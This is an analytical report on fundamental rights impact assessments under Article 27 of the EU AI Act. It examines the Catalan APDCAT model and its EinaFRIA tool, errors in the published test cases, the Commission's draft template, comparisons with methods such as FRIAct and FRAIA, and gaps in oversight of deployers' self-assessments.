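The explanations for health care and social assistance don't match the first ratings. For both rights, the team wrote that gravity had fallen from very high to high, but it had rated gravity high from the start. For social assistance, it also wrote that effort had fallen from medium to low, when it had already rated effort low. The most likely reason is that someone copied the text from another entry. The overall level stayed at medium, so a reader who checked only the final column wouldn't notice the mismatch.

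In the health care entry, the team added that severity was still medium but lower than before. This was a sensible way to record an improvement too small to change the level, and other teams could do the same. It works only if the underlying ratings have fallen, and for health care the effort rating fell but the gravity rating did not.

Access to services did not change, because it depends on how much money governments provide. Better software won't help people who can't get a device, so the town councils need to find the money or accept that some residents will go without.

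### How much work the assessments took

Mantelero and colleagues report that a first round takes two or three meetings of three hours each. A team of five would therefore spend 30 to 45 working hours in meetings. The Dutch trials needed a similar number of meeting hours, so the Catalan figure is believable.

The total workload was larger because each case went through four stages of analysis and review. The document doesn't give the time for each stage or each case. Three of the four projects also had a DPIA to draw on, but the cancer team still had to do one.

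DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), a summary from Mantelero's university centre, concludes that a well-designed FRIA isn't an excessive burden. That seems fair for a university or a large company with experienced staff, but a small organisation may need much longer to collect information from its supplier.

The document's main evidence that the assessments reduced risk is the second ratings, which the university team found hard to make. In the three cases that had them, the overall impact fell for five of the 12 rights, counting the cancer patients' right to health as one. All five reductions are forecasts by the teams that chose the safeguards.

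### What four cases can prove

The cases show that real organisations can complete the assessment, and that doing so can reveal problems early enough to change a design. Stronger evidence is needed to show whether the method reduces harm, or does so better than another method.

The people who tested the model were also developing it. They understood its terms, could ask its main author about anything unclear and had an interest in seeing it succeed. The cases therefore can't show how well the template works for a first-time user.

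The test cases also had no comparison group. Nobody assessed the same systems with a different method or recorded what the teams would have done without a FRIA. The university also carried out a DPIA, which led to separate changes, and a good data protection officer might have restricted teachers' access to individual predictions anyway. The decision to hide the risk from students is stronger evidence for the FRIA because the reason was their mental health, but a school psychologist could have suggested that too.

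The four published cases may not be typical. Mantelero and colleagues left out some assessments because they were confidential, and say that these had a significant effect on the design of the systems. The public cases could therefore understate how much the model affects design. Organisations may also have kept the most troubling systems private, in which case readers haven't seen how the method works for the hardest decisions.

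None of the cases includes a follow-up to measure harm after launch. This is understandable because several of the systems were still being developed or piloted, but the most important question, whether they cause harm in use, remains open. The university could now check whether its predictions are less accurate for some groups of students, and whether students marked as high risk stay enrolled more often than similar students did before. The company could count how many suitable employees its ranking missed.

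Mantelero and colleagues present the cases as the participants wrote them, not as models of best practice. This makes mistakes easier to find and the cases more useful for judging the method than polished examples would have been.

### Cases since the first four

More cases would help, and APDCAT has said it wants them. In Brazil, Borràs invited data protection authorities to propose new ones and said the working group would keep publishing results. According to APDCAT's *Congres CIDAI 2025* (2025), the authority was still working to add reference cases in October 2025. A brief search found no published case beyond the original four, although one may exist. The index of DPD en xarxa's combined template lists no cases.

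The most useful addition would be an assessment by an organisation that had no part in creating the model. APDCAT could give the same system to two such organisations, publish both sets of ratings and check a year later which harms had occurred. This would cost more than another worked example, but it would test whether separate teams agree and whether their forecasts are accurate.

Also, the teams in all four cases filled in the tables about 20 months before APDCAT released the EinaFRIA software, so their experience provides little evidence about how people will use it.

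Software that applies the grids consistently could prevent some of the mistakes in the cases. Detecting that limiting access doesn't make a profile accurate, or that retraining an algorithm doesn't cure a patient, is much harder for a program. These errors reached the published version despite expert review. Someone filling in the forms alone is even less likely to notice them, so asking a colleague to check the reasoning before exporting the report is worthwhile.

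## Whether a finished report will satisfy the law

A report from EinaFRIA won't satisfy Article 27 by itself. Once the duty applies in December 2027, the deployer will have to complete the European Commission's template and submit it to the market surveillance authority. A good report contains most, but not all, of the information needed for the template.

### The Commission's draft template

The AI Office wrote the draft template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the European Commission published it on 16 November 2026. The template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). The draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need to do an assessment, when to do it, and how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's obligations.

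Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also wants to test it, and gave deployers until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. Participants will apply the template to one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, the AI Office may select a balanced mix of sectors, sizes and member states. The test could provide evidence from organisations that had no part in writing the form, which the Catalan project lacks.

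After adopting the template, the Commission will turn it into an automated tool on the AI Act Single Information Platform. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* describes the platform as a central hub for information on the Act. The platform already offers a Compliance Checker, which helps organisations work out whether the Act imposes duties on them.

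ENNHRI (2025), the network of national human rights institutions, asked for a public consultation and for guidance to accompany the template. The Commission has now provided both, at least in draft. ENNHRI also wanted the template to include the "zero questions" from the Council of Europe's assessment method, which are about whether the organisation needs AI at all. The Canadian form that Mantelero cites also covers this. None of the six elements in Article 27(1) does so directly, so the consultation is a good opportunity to press for the zero questions.

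### Moving the answers into the official form

Under Article 27(3), as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, the deployer submits the completed template "as part of the notification". The Commission's announcement says deployers will also need to use the template to prepare the assessment. Read strictly, this would prevent a deployer from starting with another method. But Article 27(5) describes the template as a way to facilitate compliance, so it would be odd if the template prevented a deployer from doing a fuller analysis first. The final explanatory notice could settle this.

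APDCAT released EinaFRIA almost six weeks before the draft template appeared, so the two may not match closely. The table compares the Catalan model, which EinaFRIA follows, with the six elements of Article 27(1), not with the draft's individual questions. Those questions may be more detailed than the six elements, and the consultation may change them.

| Article 27(1) | What the Catalan model supplies | What the deployer may need to add |
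|---|---|---|
| (a) Process and intended purpose | Aims, main features and people responsible (Section A) | The point in the department's work at which staff use the system, and whether this use matches the provider's stated purpose |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | No separate question | Start date, expected end date and number of uses |
| (c) People and groups affected | Sections A and D, and the group used to rate exposure | Little, if the team named the groups precisely |
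| (d) Specific risks of harm | The affected rights, with four ratings and a reason for each | The provider's information that the team relied on |
| (e) Human oversight | Only what the team lists as a control or safeguard | Who oversees the system, what they can overrule, and how this follows the instructions for use |
| (f) Measures if harm occurs | Safeguards that limit harm | Who takes charge, and how people can complain |

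The clearest gap is the period and frequency of use. MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* (2025), part of an Italian method called FRIAct, has questions on the exact start date, the end date or expected duration, and the number of uses per day, week or month. These details help estimate how many people will be affected. The Catalan ratings don't, because exposure is a share and stays the same whether the system handles ten applications or ten thousand. For example, if the town hall expects 75 new housing applications a month for three years and the system misreads 2% of them, about 54 households will be affected.

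For human oversight, the town hall could write that a housing officer reads each application before seeing its score and can overrule the ranking. It should state how it trains officers to do this, and check that the arrangement follows the supplier's instructions. Under element (f), it could list the officer who corrects mistakes by phone, the emergency flats, and the manager who can suspend the system.

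The tax checks are harder to place. The town hall's residual rating depends heavily on them, but they prevent harm, while element (f) concerns measures for when harm has occurred. This gap arose during the drafting of the Act. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, the version the European Parliament introduced in June 2023 also required a detailed plan of mitigation measures. Unless the final template has a separate question on prevention, the town hall should describe the checks under element (d), next to the risk they reduce.

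It should also report the level before and after safeguards. If the form contained only "medium", the authority wouldn't know that the level had been high, or that it could be high again if the tax checks failed. The labels need explaining too, because an authority in another country may never have seen the Catalan scales. For example, "effort: low" would be clearer as "most mistakes take an applicant less than a week to correct".

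Some of the tool's contents, including the relevant court rulings, supply chain checks and staff training in fundamental rights, have no obvious place among the six elements. A deployer can probably attach the full report, since the template is only "part of" the notification. This is usually the better choice, even if the deployer hesitates to send the authority a record of disagreements and weak evidence, because a reader who knows where the team was unsure can check those points first.

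Neither document guarantees that the deployer has complied with the law. Rijo quotes no promise from APDCAT that a market surveillance authority will accept the results. Even a FRIA that meets every requirement of Article 27 doesn't make the system lawful. If the housing system discriminates against recent arrivals, they can still rely on equality law.

### How other methods compare

The closest method is in Mantelero's May 2026 research ethics note. According to Rijo, it rates each right on the same four indicators and doesn't convert the results to numbers or average them. The note's annex gives examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the Charter, which could help EinaFRIA users choose which rights to assess.

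The note states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", although readers could mistake it for the official method because it carries the Commission's name. The claim that it is aligned with the AI Act is Mantelero's own. The note also predates some of the law. Rijo found that it cites only the 2024 version of the Act, and that its author last checked the cited websites in May 2024. Its similarity to the Catalan model doesn't independently confirm that the method works, because Mantelero led the work on both.

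#### FRIAct

In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues propose FRIAct for deployers of high-risk systems, including those that use generative AI. FRIAct uses scores from 1 to 10 instead of the Catalan model's four levels. The deployer scores the intensity of the harm and the effort needed to put it right, and severity is the average of the two. The probability score reflects how likely the system is to make a harmful error and, after launch, also its measured performance. Multiplying severity by probability gives an impact score of up to 100 for each right.

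A separate questionnaire about the system's design, data and oversight produces a risk score for the system as a whole. FRIAct rescales this score to a maximum of 100 and combines it with the impact score:

final score for a right = 0.3 × questionnaire score + 0.7 × impact score

Suppose the town hall rates the harm to a family that loses housing because it was wrongly ranked at 9 for intensity, 4 for effort and 5 for likelihood. Severity is 6.5, so the impact score is 32.5. With a questionnaire score of 40, the final score is 12 + 22.75, or 34.75. If the town hall then gets better documents about the training data and the questionnaire score falls to 20, the final score drops to 28.75, even if the risk to the family hasn't changed.

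The decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. Cosentini and colleagues say that both the 30/70 weighting and the thresholds that trigger different responses are arbitrary. Someone could reasonably choose 50/50 instead, which would raise the town hall's first score to 36.25.

Multiplying severity by probability also makes very different harms look equal. A catastrophic harm with severity 10 and probability 2 scores 20, as does a trivial harm with severity 2 and probability 10. ENNHRI wants assessments to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which severity matters more than likelihood and a very severe but unlikely harm is still a priority. It is unclear whether the Catalan grid meets this standard, because no published rating combines low likelihood with very high severity.

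The performance measure is a bigger problem. A system with 80% accuracy gets a performance-risk score of only 2 out of 10, although it would make 180 mistakes on the town hall's 900 applications. The system could be wrong about all 90 applications from recent arrivals, and the overall accuracy figure would not show this.

FRIAct has one feature that the Catalan model lacks and would benefit from. If a deployer answers that staff can't override the system's decisions or correct unfair behaviour, for example, the assessment stops immediately, and the deployer has to change the system before continuing.

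#### Methods built on discussion

FRAIA, the Dutch assessment that Utrecht University tested on 15 algorithms, is suitable for both governments and businesses, according to Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*. Its main questions cover which rights the algorithm infringes, how likely this is, what it means for an individual, whether the impact is proportionate to the algorithm's purpose, and whether the reasoning is easy to explain. Participants therefore discuss likelihood, although the assessment grades only seriousness.

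Organisations can use FRAIA on their own, but Data School at Utrecht University also provides experienced moderators and a one-day course for staff who will lead sessions. A moderator can question an answer that sounds good but doesn't explain anything, which is much harder to do with a form. ENNHRI cites Rotterdam, where an assessment concluded that the city shouldn't use a fraud detection system because of doubts about its transparency and legality.

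The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights is mainly for public authorities, but any organisation can use it. It divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire with extensive contributions from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. *Proposing PaFRIA* makes participation the basis of the whole assessment.

| Method | Intended users | How it rates | Result | Role of affected people |
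|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan model and EinaFRIA | Organisations that develop or use AI | Four indicators with four levels each | One level per right, no total | Prompts about whom to involve, but no procedure |
| Research ethics note | Applicants for EU research funding and their reviewers | Same four indicators and levels | One level per right, no total | A section on the role of participation |
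| FRIAct | Deployers of high-risk systems | Scores from 1 to 10, combined by formulas | One score per right, partly based on a score for the whole system | Questions about vulnerable groups |
| FRAIA | Governments and businesses | Group discussion, with grades for seriousness | A judgement on whether the impact is proportionate | Interest groups or citizens' panels may attend |
| ECNL and Danish Institute guide | Mainly public authorities | Structured discussion in five phases | A basis for deciding whether to deploy | Affected groups contribute their knowledge |

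An organisation can combine these methods. The town hall could ask a moderator to lead the discussion, consult applicants as ECNL recommends, and record the ratings and reasons in EinaFRIA. It would then still have to complete the official template.

### Whether software suits the task

Some critics argue that nobody can automate compliance with fundamental rights. Mantelero himself has warned that automating a questionnaire makes it harder to capture context. The objection would be strong against a program that decided which rights an AI system affects or whether a limit on those rights is proportionate. Those judgements depend on local facts and legal arguments, and careful lawyers may disagree about them.

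EinaFRIA automates much less than that. APDCAT's 2025 plans included more automation, but version 1.0.0 only calculates the levels from the user's ratings and produces the report. A person could do both with a printed copy of the grids, but would probably make more mistakes.

The objection would become more serious if a later version suggested the rights, ratings or safeguards. A user might accept a suggested "low" without thinking, and the report would look the same as one based on an afternoon's discussion. If APDCAT adds suggestions, the tool should make users enter their own ratings first and show in the report where these differed from the suggested ones.

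Article 27(5) requires the AI Office to provide an automated tool, so the EU has already accepted some use of software. Going by the Commission's description, this tool will be an online version of the form rather than a program that evaluates the answers.

#### The risk of box-ticking

ECNL warns that the temptation to turn a FRIA into a simple checklist is "strong and inherently dangerous". The Catalan model is harder to reduce to a checklist than a multiple-choice questionnaire, because most of its questions need a written answer. The Polytechnic University of Turin presented the test cases as evidence that organisations could avoid long checklists.

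But people can also give empty answers to open questions. The test teams wrote "not applicable" for several questions that clearly applied to their systems, and a user in a hurry can choose four ratings in a few seconds. A user could also have a chatbot write all the explanations, and these might sound convincing without containing any facts about the people affected. A reviewer can ask where a particular figure came from, or how the team knows that complaints take a week.

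This problem affects the official template at least as much, because every deployer with an Article 27 duty has to complete it, including those that would prefer not to. An authority can see immediately whether a deployer has submitted the form, but it may need days to find out whether the answers are true. A deployer that cares only about avoiding a penalty will therefore put its effort into completing the form.

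ENNHRI recommends that the Commission use the template to require expertise in fundamental rights. It is particularly concerned that organisations will hand the whole assessment to their data protection officer to save time. This could easily happen with EinaFRIA, since it comes from a data protection authority whose network is made up of these officers. The program can't detect whether one person or a team entered the ratings, so the report should list who took part and what each person contributed.

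#### The case for a fixed procedure

Supporters of structured tools argue that many organisations need help just to get started. FRA's *Hochrisiko-KI* (2025) supports this argument with its finding that people who work with high-risk AI lack know-how. A small council without specialist staff is unlikely to devise a good method and may not be able to pay someone else to do so. It would probably write a page of general assurances, whereas with EinaFRIA it at least has to consider probability, exposure, gravity and effort separately.

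A saved project also makes repeat assessments easier. *Fundamental rights impact assessment* cites Council of Europe guidelines that recommend assessments before public procurement, during development and at regular milestones. Few organisations would write a new report each time, but many could reopen an existing one and change any outdated ratings.

Structured records could also help reviewers. Suppose 40 councils bought the same housing system and saved their assessments in the same format. If 35 rated the risk of discrimination as high and five rated it as low, a reviewer would know to read those five reports first. Those five councils might have better safeguards or might have missed the problem.

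For now, the benefit of sharing assessments is mostly theoretical. EinaFRIA works offline, so APDCAT doesn't automatically receive any assessments, and councils would have to share their files themselves. Sharing also makes it easier for a council to copy a neighbour's project and change the name but not the reasons, even though its applicants are different. Sharing works best when the second council reuses the first one's description of the system but rates the risks itself before looking at the first council's risk levels.

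The argument for a fixed procedure is convincing for small organisations, as long as they don't treat the form as a substitute for expertise. It is weaker for a large bank or ministry, which can afford to consult affected people, measure errors by group and adapt the method to its own system.

A team could also use the two tools at different stages, writing candid first ratings in EinaFRIA without sending the draft to anyone, then entering the final answers in the Commission's online form. A deployer should find out who can see unfinished answers before drafting in the online form.

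### Whether anyone checks the result

The most serious objection is that organisations assess themselves. An organisation that wants to use a system, and may already have paid for it, decides how harmful the system is and whether the remaining harm is acceptable. This is a problem with Article 27 rather than with EinaFRIA, because deployers would still be assessing themselves if they all filled in the official form by hand.

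Russo Botero and Scott criticise the duty for its limited scope, minimal procedural safeguards and lack of binding requirements for public participation. Their report presents the position of IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations that campaigns on human rights and digital technology. Their criticism of the safeguards is fair, because Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the results before the system goes into use.

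Under Article 36 of the GDPR, an organisation whose DPIA still shows a high risk after safeguards must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. Article 27 of the AI Act has no such requirement. A town hall could therefore report a very high residual impact on the right to housing assistance and launch the system the next day without breaching that article. It might breach other laws, and the authority could step in later, but by then the system might already have moved families down the list.

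Outside bodies have some power to investigate. ENNHRI explains that authorities protecting fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of a system, and that it must inform them when it identifies a risk to those rights. By the time of ENNHRI's statement, at least 15 member states, including Spain and Croatia, had given this role to their national human rights institutions.

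Oversight bodies need enough staff to use these powers. FRA (2025) recommends that the EU and its member states give them sufficient funding, staff and technical support. Without these resources, an authority might store thousands of completed templates and read very few. Structured answers could help it choose which to read, but it would still need staff to visit a housing department and compare the report with what happens there.

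Publishing the reports would let other people check them too. ENNHRI wants public registers of FRIA findings, with narrow exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. It argues that people can't challenge a harmful decision effectively if they don't know how the system works or what risks the organisation using it identified. For example, a rejected housing applicant might learn from the register that the town hall knew its system handled irregular incomes poorly.

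The Act already provides part of this for public bodies. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists a separate registration duty under Article 49(3), and Annex VIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public deployers to include a summary of the FRIA's findings when they register. A short summary may be too vague to help an applicant, and the duty doesn't cover a private bank acting on its own behalf. The Netherlands has a broader register of government algorithms. It is currently voluntary, but the government intends to make it compulsory for algorithms with a significant impact.

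ENNHRI also wants assessments to cover harm to society, such as damage to democracy or the environment. Article 27 refers to risks for people and groups, so it is unclear how much harm to society a deployer has to include. The Catalan ratings don't fit such harms well. A social media system that gradually makes political debate more extreme also harms people who have never used it, but the exposure rating counts only people subject to the system. A team that finds such a harm should describe it separately instead of rating it under one right.
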